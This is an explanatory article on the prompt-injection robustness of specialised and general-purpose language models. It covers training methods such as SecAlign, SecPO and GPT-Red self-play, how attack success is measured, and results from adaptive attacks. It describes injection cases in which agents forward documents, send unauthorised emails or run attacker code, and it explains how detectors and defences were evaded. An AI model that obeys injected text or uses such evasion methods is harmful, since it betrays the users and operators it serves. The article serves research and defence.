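# Prompt-Injection Robustness of Specialised and General-Purpose Language Models

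## Prompt injection, and what it means for a model to be specialised

A prompt injection is an instruction, placed in text that a language model reads, that makes the model act against what its user or operator asked. Prompt injection became a serious security problem once companies connected language models to email, files and web browsers and let them work as agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools.

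OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the main points of their unread emails. An attacker has sent one of the emails, with instructions to ignore the user's request and forward tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read the email to summarise it, so it also reads the instructions. If it follows them, the attacker gets the documents through no fault of the user. OpenAI's automated attacker found a similar injection that worked. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent came across a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

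The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. A sentence submitted for translation contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. Jon Cefalu had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the instruction is in material that the model retrieves, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat.

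### One stream of words

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence can include the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but the following April he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,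 took the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argues that a model has no internal category of "data" or "instruction" for a fix to enforce, and that injection may therefore never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that mark it as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect where the model internally treats text as coming from. They trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source it assigns to each token. Then they took a short conversation about gardening, including the model's private reasoning, and tagged all of it as the user's. For the passages written in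 the style of the model's reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% that the source was the model's reasoning, and only 2% that it was the user. Text that sounds as if it came from a trusted source is treated as if it did, even when it is tagged differently. This demonstration used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others.

So a model has to learn the boundary between instructions and data, and it may learn it only partly. Any resistance to prompt injection has to come from training or from the software around the model, so it makes sense to ask whether special training helps.

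### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the operator, which is the company or person that set up the chatbot. The operator gives the chatbot instructions, and the user types a message that overrides them. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to make absurd threats.

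In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack arrives in third-party material, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the user is often the person harmed. The attacker needs no access to the system, only the ability to change something it will read. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score applications, a job applicant could attack it by hiding text in a CV.

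In a jailbreak, the user instead tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. There may be no third party or operator's prompt.

These categories overlap, and people who work on them disagree about the borders. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison objected to this usage in March 2024, arguing that an injection requires someone to join trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. A practical reason to side with him is that an injected request may contain nothing harmful in itself. For example, a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address is an attack only because of who wrote it, so a filter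 trained to spot requests for napalm recipes can't be expected to stop it.

Several of the main studies nevertheless test both jailbreaks and injections. Ye and colleagues used the same attack, a forged passage of the model's reasoning, in two settings. As a chat jailbreak, it succeeded on 17 to 52% of harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-5 models and on more than 80% against the other three models. As an injection hidden in a web page, aimed at making an agent upload a secret file, it succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. Resistance in the chat test was evidently a poor predictor of resistance in the agent test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, some meant for jailbreaks and others for injections. They warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues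 (2026) exclude malicious users and study only indirect injection.

### Four senses of "specialised"

People call a model specialised for quite different reasons, and evidence about one sort of specialisation says little about another.

A robustness-trained model is an ordinary instruction-following model that its developer has trained further on examples of injections, so that it learns to ignore them. In *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (2026), Sandoval recalls doing this with GPT-3 models as early as 2022, by marking off the user's content and teaching the model to disregard any directions inside the marks. Chen and colleagues describe a more recent method, used to train a model called Meta-SecAlign. The trainers take a request with accompanying data and insert an unrelated request into the data. They then generate an answer to each request and train the model to prefer the answer to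 the real one. The injections used to train Meta-SecAlign followed a fixed template. In adversarial training, which is more demanding, the trainers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns and train it to resist them. SecPO, the method Chen and colleagues propose, includes this step.

A single-task model does one job and is not designed to follow instructions in general. Most commercial models are first trained on a vast body of text, which produces a base model, and later trained to follow instructions. The Jatmo method skips the later stage and trains the base model directly on one task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) rebuilt Jatmo for summarising product reviews, using 1,500 training examples. Each example paired three reviews of beauty products with a short summary and contained no instructions. The hope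 is that a model which has never learned to follow instructions will treat an injected one as more text to summarise.

A domain-tuned model is a general-purpose model with further training on material from one field, such as medicine or cybersecurity. This is probably what most buyers mean by "specialised". But training on a field does not by itself teach a model whose instructions to follow, so a medical model that still follows instructions can follow them from the wrong person unless someone has also trained it not to.

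An injection detector is a separate model that reads text before or while the main model does and flags anything that looks like an injection. It requires no change to the main model, but it is also a language model reading hostile text, so it can be injected too. Willison's 2022 post included an example by Marco Buono in which the attacker added a line telling the detector to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector complied. NIST also warns that detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

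A general-purpose model, by contrast, is trained to follow instructions of any kind, though the leading ones are now also trained against injections. OpenAI's December 2025 update put a newly adversarially trained model behind the Atlas browser agent, which the company counts among its most general-purpose products, and Willison reported in June 2025 that Google's strategy for securing agents also included adversarial training. A specialised model can also remain general-purpose. Chen and colleagues applied SecPO to a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, and saw no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction-following, science and mathematics.

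The labels are therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask how a given model was trained and tested. In a controlled experiment the difference in training is known, because the experiment compares a robustness-trained model with the same model before that training (the undefended model). For a commercial product, readers usually have to rely on outsiders' findings and the system card, a document that reports the developer's own tests of a model at release.

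### How testers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the attacker achieves their goal. "How often" can mean several things. Suppose a tester sets up ten scenarios, each a legitimate task with an injection somewhere in the material, and makes five attempts at each. In one scenario, all five attempts work. In two others, only one attempt works, and it isn't the first. In the remaining seven, every attempt fails.

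- Per attempt, the rate is 7 successes out of 50, or 14%.
- Per scenario, with only the first attempt at each, it is 1 out of 10, or 10%.
- Per scenario, counting any in which at least one of the five attempts works, it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. This is ASR@5, and in general ASR@k for k attempts.

All three figures describe the same model on the same day, and one cannot calculate the last from the first. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.86⁵ of the time, or about 53%, but the true figure is 30% because the successes are concentrated in one weak scenario. Published studies also differ in which kind of figure they report. Suri and McCrae report the share of 72 injection prompts that worked for each of two attack goals, while Chen and colleagues report ASR@800, the success rate when an attacker gets 800 tries at each task, on AgentDojo,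 a widely used set of simulated agent tasks.

The kind of attack matters as much as how results are counted. A static attack is fixed in advance and is the same for every model. In an adaptive attack, a person or a program tries an injection on the model, or on a close copy of it, then uses the response to revise the injection and tries again. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rely only on the wording of the prompt. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A low success rate for static attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has yet made a serious attempt to break the defence.

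A test score can also depend on more than the model. Safeguards are protections outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), such as detectors or a rule that the user must confirm before the agent sends an email. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and repeatedly passes the model's output to a tool and the tool's result back to the model. When a company reports that its product blocked an attack, the model, the safeguards or the harness may have stopped it, and their effects can be hard to tell apart from outside.

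The final measure is utility, or how well the model does its proper task, with or without an attack present. Testers need it because a model that refused every request would have a perfect security score. The usual checks can still miss some damage. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a model translating a set of customer reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. The model can obey the instruction, translate it like any other sentence, or silently leave it out. Leaving it out counts as secure, and the translation still reads smoothly without it. The paper compares two published defences that both scored about 99% on security with the same small Llama model, using 574 examples that had hijacked the undefended version. With SecAlign, the training used in Meta-SecAlign, the model handled the planted text as data in 54% of the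 examples and dropped it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it handled the text as data in 27% and dropped it in 60%. Dropping the text is a fault in a translator, though it might be acceptable in an agent that moves money.

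## Why training on attacks might work, and why it might not

Language models learn from examples to follow instructions, so more examples might teach them which instructions to ignore. Most published methods build on earlier ones, and each is meant to fix a weakness in the one before it.

### A label for untrusted text

A model first needs a way to tell which text to distrust. *StruQ* (2024) splits the input into a prompt, which the model should obey, and data, which it should use but not obey. Software puts each part in its own slot before passing the input to the model, and *StruQ* trains a base model to answer requests in this format. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on StruQ, keep this design in SecPO, putting the user's request in a message of type "user" and the email or web page in a message of type "input".

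Such a label is useful only if attackers can't forge it. Chen and colleagues assume that a well-written software library will stop untrusted text from closing its own message and opening a trusted one. An attacker can still write something that looks like the end of a message, and the model has to learn not to treat the imitation as real.

### Training on pairs of answers

SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign use the pairs of answers described earlier to train a model to respect the boundary. For Meta-SecAlign, the planted request comes from another record in the same public collection. The undefended model generates the desired answer from the original record and the undesired answer from the planted request alone, so nobody has to write or grade anything by hand.

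In an example from *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026), the user asks a true-or-false question about whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, and the correct answer is "True". The planted request is a multiplication with the answer "98". The model should learn to prefer "True" to "98" when the input contains both requests.

The trainers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model to prefer some answers to others. Let x be the clean input and x′ the same input with an injection. Let y₊ be the desired answer and y₋ the undesired one. The model in training gives answer y to input x with probability π(y|x), and the undefended model, which stays frozen as a reference, does so with probability π₀(y|x). Training minimises the loss

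−log σ(m), where m = β log( π(y₊|x′) / π₀(y₊|x′) ) − β log( π(y₋|x′) / π₀(y₋|x′) ).

The first ratio measures how much more likely the desired answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the undesired answer. The margin m is positive when the model has moved towards the user's answer and away from the attacker's. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls towards zero as the margin grows. The constant β, which is 0.1 in Chen and colleagues' runs, sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin.

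### The trouble with an undefended reference

The margin measures progress from the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, where that model tends to obey the attacker. Chen and colleagues see this as a flaw in Meta-SecAlign. Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty normally protects a model's usefulness, but here it also keeps the model close to the behaviour that the trainers want to remove.

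To find a better reference, they imagine an ideal model, the oracle, with two properties. An injection never changes its answers, so π*(·|x′) = π*(·|x). On clean input it behaves just like the undefended model, so π*(·|x) = π₀(·|x). Together these give

π*(·|x′) = π₀(·|x).

Nobody has such a model, but its answers to the training inputs are easy to obtain. The trainers made each injected input from a clean one, so they can simply give the clean one to the undefended model. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives the SecPO loss:

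−log σ(s), where s = β log( π(y₊|x′) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x′) / π₀(y₋|x) ).

The only change is that the reference model reads x instead of x′.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the injection swayed the undefended model. Let Δ be the amount by which the injection raised the log-odds of the undesired answer over the desired one. Then s = m − βΔ. For any single example, the two losses push the model's weights in the same direction, but SecPO multiplies the push by

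(1 + eᵐ) / (1 + eᵐ⁻ᵝᐞ), with m − βΔ as the exponent in the denominator.

At the start of training, m is 0. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 20, the factor is 2/(1 + e⁻²), or about 1.76. An injection that had no effect on the undefended model has Δ = 0, so its factor is 1.

The gap widens during training. When m reaches 2 in this example, training has just cancelled the injection's effect. DPO's weight on the example has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, while SecPO's has fallen only from 0.88 to 0.5, which is about 4.2 times DPO's. DPO's push therefore weakens early on the examples where the injection most affected the undefended model. A higher learning rate would not fix this, because it would enlarge the push equally for every example. In Chen and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-probability of the undesired answers fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

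They acknowledge a gap in their proof that training with the SecPO loss moves a model toward the oracle. The proof assumes that preferences between answers are probabilistic and follow a standard statistical model, but in their training pairs the same answer always wins. The comparison of the two pushes is plain algebra, so it doesn't need this assumption.

The definition of the oracle also has a drawback. The ideal answer is the one the oracle would give if the injection weren't there, so an ideal translator of customer reviews would leave out the planted sentence, which is the fault described earlier. Chen and colleagues distinguish between ignoring injected text and processing it as data, and they trained only for the first.

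### Attackers that learn from the model

A better loss doesn't help much if the training attacks are easy. A model may simply learn to recognise the fixed template of Meta-SecAlign's injections. Chen and colleagues' adversarial training instead searches for a strong attack on each example:

1. An attacker, which is another language model, proposes eight injections.
2. The model in training, in its current state, answers the input with each injection in place.
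3. A third model acts as judge. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and suggests improvements.
4. The attacker revises its proposals. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the software keeps the injection with the highest score.
5. The trainers put that injection into the example and update the model with the SecPO loss.

The attacks in the next batch of examples then target a slightly stronger model. One injection from this process is an instruction to write an anagram, presented as a validation step that the user's programming request requires.

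The main obstacle had been the amount of computation required. Gong and colleagues judged it impractical to optimise the wording of injections token by token during training, since this would increase the computation more than ten-thousandfold. Chen and colleagues avoided token-by-token search by having commercial models write the attacks, with many queries running at once. Training the small Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They then saved the attacks and reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on eight processors. Qwen's resistance to adaptive attacks improved greatly, even though the search had aimed the training attacks at Llama.

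In this loop only the defender learns. The attacker is an off-the-shelf model that starts afresh with each example. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI also trains the attacker, through self-play. Each round begins with a task, a defender from a pool of models, a place where untrusted text enters, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker, GPT-Red, drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response. Automatic checks then reject any final version that breaks the rules. GPT-Red may alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, because a real attacker could not rewrite the whole conversation.

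The defender then continues its task with the injection in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, updates both models. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which gives the defenders harder attacks to train against. In smaller trials, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that didn't learn.

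The pool of defenders matters because, in early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. With several opponents, it has to probe each for its own weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine models often failed against the other eight.

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that learned alongside GPT-Red. Less capable precursors of GPT-Red had helped to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so few other developers could copy it.

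### What training can miss

Adversarial training can only use the attacks that the attacker finds. In OpenAI's self-play runs, simple attempts to override the operator's instructions appeared early, and forged passages of the model's own reasoning appeared only later. A shorter run might have produced defenders that had never trained against a forged passage. Outsiders would still have found the weakness, since Ye and colleagues discovered the same kind of attack independently.

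The attacker's goals can also be too narrow. Gong and colleagues point out that "98" is easy to tell apart from "True" because it is the wrong type of answer. But if a shopping assistant should recommend product 1 and an injection tells it to recommend product 3, the wrong answer looks just like a right one. To address this, they have a model write injections whose answers are wrong but close to correct, such as "False" in the weather example, and give the closest ones the most weight in training.

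Resistance spreads somewhat beyond the training examples. Gong and colleagues' method also helped against machine-optimised strings that the training hadn't included. Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary requests, with no agent tasks, and their model still resisted injections much better when it worked as an agent. So the model learns more than a list of attacks, though nobody can say in advance how far the resistance will spread.

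Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked against their defended Qwen model in simulated agent tasks, and found that the injections often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small program with weak cryptography. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the program. In 75 of one group of 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

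Some attacks contain no instruction for a model to ignore. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted false data that agents acted on as if it were trustworthy. They found that such flaws let an attacker run code through three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues expect more such attacks, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software as the obvious fix.

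In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. They describe an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The request is ordinary, but whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored everything in the email would avoid being fooled by a false claim, but it would also be unable to act on a true one.

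They also tested whether training against injections improves this sort of judgement. In the test, the user asked only for a summary of emails that invited a reply or claimed the assistant had permission to send one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sent unauthorised replies about half the time, and the SecAlign-trained version did so 85 to 88% of the time. One explanation they offer is that the training taught the model to suppress recognisable attack patterns, which these polite business emails didn't contain.

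An adaptive attacker can exploit the same weakness. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. The emails got the assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% before any revision. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant's instructions told it not to ask the user before sending, which made the test harder to pass.

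### Is complete prevention impossible?

Many writers conclude that prompt injection can't be fully prevented. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents in healthcare, calls it "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" because instructions and data share one stream. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But a shared stream doesn't by itself prove that prevention is impossible, because a model might learn to tell instructions from data. Several papers from 2026 try to prove that it is impossible.

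*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe, all at once. For example, prompts could be arranged along a line, with a danger score that rises smoothly from left to right. Prompts to the left of zero are safe, but the prompt at zero, the threshold, doesn't count as safe. A filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes no sudden jumps must also leave the prompt at zero unchanged, so not every result is safe.

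A computer has checked the proof, so any doubt is about how well it fits real systems. The basic theorem guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold. Showing that clearly dangerous prompts get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises. The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that make sudden jumps, as real ones can when they block a prompt outright. It doesn't apply to training the model either, as Bhatt and colleagues state, so it isn't evidence against robustness-trained models.

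Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, deal with the model itself. Suppose someone must guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text is trusted, and that both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. A TV of 0.98 would give an error rate of 1%, and only complete separation gives zero.

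Some overlap is certain where text first enters the model, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, the representation also reflects the surrounding text and any labels. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the distributions still overlap there. Ye and colleagues' experiments make this assumption plausible for current models, but they don't show that every future model must have the same weakness.

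The rest of Pant and colleagues' argument is about disguised attacks. They require that a model's decisions about tools and permissions stay the same when an attacker encodes the same content differently. Training can't guarantee this, because there are infinitely many encodings and only finitely many training examples. The point is fair, but the requirement is an odd measure of resistance to injection. Even a tiny change in probability would violate it, and a model that obeyed every injection in every encoding would satisfy it. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't determine how often attacks will succeed.

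Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no training can prevent errors when an attack looks identical to a legitimate request. Suppose an agent is told that the head of department approved a refund. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it pays with the same probability, p. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The result holds equally for specialised models, general-purpose models and human clerks.

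The proof depends on the two situations being indistinguishable. If the agent could look up the approval in the department's own records, the problem would disappear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. The theorem also doesn't establish how often these cases arise, so it sets no minimum attack success rate for a real product. An agent can avoid the attack entirely by rejecting every claim it can't verify, but it would then reject claims from some honest users too.

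This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' optimism, because they define the problem more narrowly. They assume that the agent knows which text is untrusted and should never follow instructions in it. Then an ideal answer always exists, and training can aim for it. Those assumptions fit an agent summarising a web page quite well, but not one whose user wants it to act on what strangers write, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

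Software outside the model can provide guarantees that training can't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about agents that permanently lose access to the tools an injection could misuse once they have read any untrusted text. The proof shows that such an agent is secure in the sense that an injection can't cause leaks that a reference agent couldn't also produce. This holds however the model responds to the injection, within stated limits. For example, each injection may trigger only one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a model that uses a secret to determine when it follows the injection. Losing tools also makes the agent less useful. If it can no longer send email, it can read a message but can't reply.

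## Controlled experiments: the same model with and without adversarial training

The impossibility proofs don't show how often injections succeed against a real model, or how much training changes that. The cleanest way to measure this is to train a copy of a model to resist injections, then attack both versions. The copy differs from the original only in that training, so if both get the same tasks, scoring rule and number of attempts, any difference too large for chance must come from the training. Two commercial models differ in size, training data, safeguards and much else, so a gap between their scores could have many causes.

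An adaptive attacker tailors the injections to each copy of the model, so their wording can't be held constant. Testers instead fix the attacker's method and budget.

### Good scores against fixed attacks

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared the open model Llama-3.3-70B with and without adversarial training. On SEP, a benchmark that plants an unrelated instruction in the data accompanying an ordinary request, static attacks succeeded in 99.7% of examples before training and 4.0% after it. On two benchmarks for agents with tools, the success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5% (InjecAgent) and from 14.7% to 1.9% (AgentDojo). The largest drop across eight utility benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points.

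Task completion depended heavily on where the training examples placed the injection. The earlier SecAlign recipe always put it at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo the last instruction could be the user's own request, and the model then gave an empty reply. It completed 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Its attack success rate was 0%, presumably in part because an empty reply doesn't carry out the attacker's instruction either. Moving about half of the training injections to the start of the data raised task completion to 84.5%.

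Attacks on SEP succeeded 4.0% of the time after training on example answers written by the undefended Llama, and 36.2% of the time after training on answers written by GPT-5. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-5 writing differently from Llama, so that part of the training went into changing Llama's style instead of its handling of injections.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

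All the attacks behind these figures were fixed in advance. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including Meta-SecAlign, against attackers that could adapt. For each defence they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to break it. In the search attack, a language model revised the injections, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the scores were also used to update the attacking model's weights. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

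The study includes Meta-SecAlign alongside Llama-3.3-70B, the model it came from. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 35% of the time against Llama and 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The adaptive search succeeded in 100% of scenarios against Llama and 96% against Meta-SecAlign, though training raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 to 37.

StruQ, the forerunner of Meta-SecAlign, failed in every case tested. The attacker usually succeeded by imitating a message from the system's operator. Among defences against jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers, which trains the model, failed on 100% of harmful requests, and RPO, which adds an optimised defensive prompt, failed on 96 to 98%.

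Seven of the other defences leave the model's weights alone and add something around it, which allows the same sort of before-and-after comparison. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model:

| Defence added | Static ASR | Adaptive search ASR | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
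| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four injection detectors, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked harmless. One described deleting a file as company policy for rescheduled meetings. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag a lot of ordinary office email. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, an advantage most real attackers would lack.

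MELON reruns the agent with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. With Llama as the underlying model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with it. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Nasr and colleagues got past this check and still made the main model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

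People did better than the search software. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the software succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in all 29.

These are close to worst-case figures. The attackers had hundreds of tries and ample computing power, and Nasr and colleagues were not trying to measure how much effort each defence took to break. But the original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero.

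Nasr and colleagues, who presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026, saw a parallel with image classifiers. Training classifiers on fixed attacks had failed in the same way, and they became robust only when trained on attacks optimised against them as they learned. It was still unclear whether this would also hold for prompt injection.

### Training on optimised attacks

SecPO, published in October 2026, is the most thorough test of that idea on open models. Chen wrote it with colleagues including Chawin Sitawarin, who had built the search attack for *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper compares three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.6-27B: the undefended model, a copy trained with Meta-SecAlign and a copy trained with SecPO.

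Both kinds of training used 19,157 examples from the same public collection of ordinary requests. SecPO differed in its loss function and in its injections, which came from the 240-attempt search described earlier. Qwen was trained on the injections saved from Llama's run, so only Llama had adversarial training in the strict sense.

The test attacks differed from the one used in training. For the static test, Chen and colleagues tried six templates on each of SEP's 9,160 examples and counted the attack on an example as successful if any template worked. For the adaptive tests, they used three methods on 1,024 examples. "Genetic" is their reconstruction of Nasr and colleagues' search. TAP searches by growing a tree of variations and pruning the weak branches. Both got 800 attempts per example. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each target, and then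 got ten attempts.

SEP's official check looks for a word that the planted instruction should produce. This can give false positives, because a word such as "cat" also appears inside "indicate". When the word appeared, Chen and colleagues therefore asked three language models, three times each, whether the answer had obeyed the injection. They counted the injection as successful only if all nine replies were yes. This rule agreed with their own judgement on all 1,024 outputs they read.

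The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. AgentDyn and DTaP are further benchmarks of agent tasks, with fixed attacks.

| Model | Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SEP, static | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| | SEP, Genetic, ASR@800 | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| | SEP, TAP, ASR@800 | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| | SEP, PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
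| Qwen3.6-27B | SEP, static | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| | SEP, Genetic, ASR@800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| | SEP, TAP, ASR@800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| | SEP, PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| | AgentDojo, static | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| | AgentDojo, Genetic, ASR@800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| | AgentDyn, static | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| | DTaP, static | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta-SecAlign scored almost as well as SecPO against the static attacks on SEP, but almost as badly as no defence against the adaptive ones. Training on weak attacks had taught both models to resist little else. For Qwen, the static scores of 2.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% with SecPO gave no reason to expect adaptive scores of 93.7% and 13.3%.

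In the adaptive AgentDojo test, the search found a successful attack in 65 of 80 scenarios for undefended Qwen, 63 for Meta-SecAlign and 7 for SecPO. With only 80 scenarios, SecPO's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 17%, which is still far below the other two. That range accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for variation between training runs. Every AgentDojo run used prompt sandwiching, so the "undefended" Qwen was not strictly undefended.

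### Stronger attacks or a better loss?

SecPO changes both the training attacks and the loss, so Chen and colleagues also trained models with the stronger attacks and the old DPO loss. For Qwen, the stronger attacks alone reduced the Genetic success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%. For Llama, the corresponding rates were 89.1%, 29.2% and 12.3%.

How much each change helps depends on the attack. Against PISmith, training on the stronger attacks alone took Qwen from 94.0% to 6.5%, and adding the new loss lowered this only slightly further, to 1.8%. Chen and colleagues report no result under Genetic, TAP or PISmith for a model trained with the new loss on the old, weak attacks, so the study doesn't show what the loss would achieve alone.

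The new loss also did not help against every attack. Chen and colleagues tried two attacks on Llama that need access to the model's weights, which attackers in their main tests do not have. With strong training attacks used both with and without the new loss, the new loss cut one attack's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the other's rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

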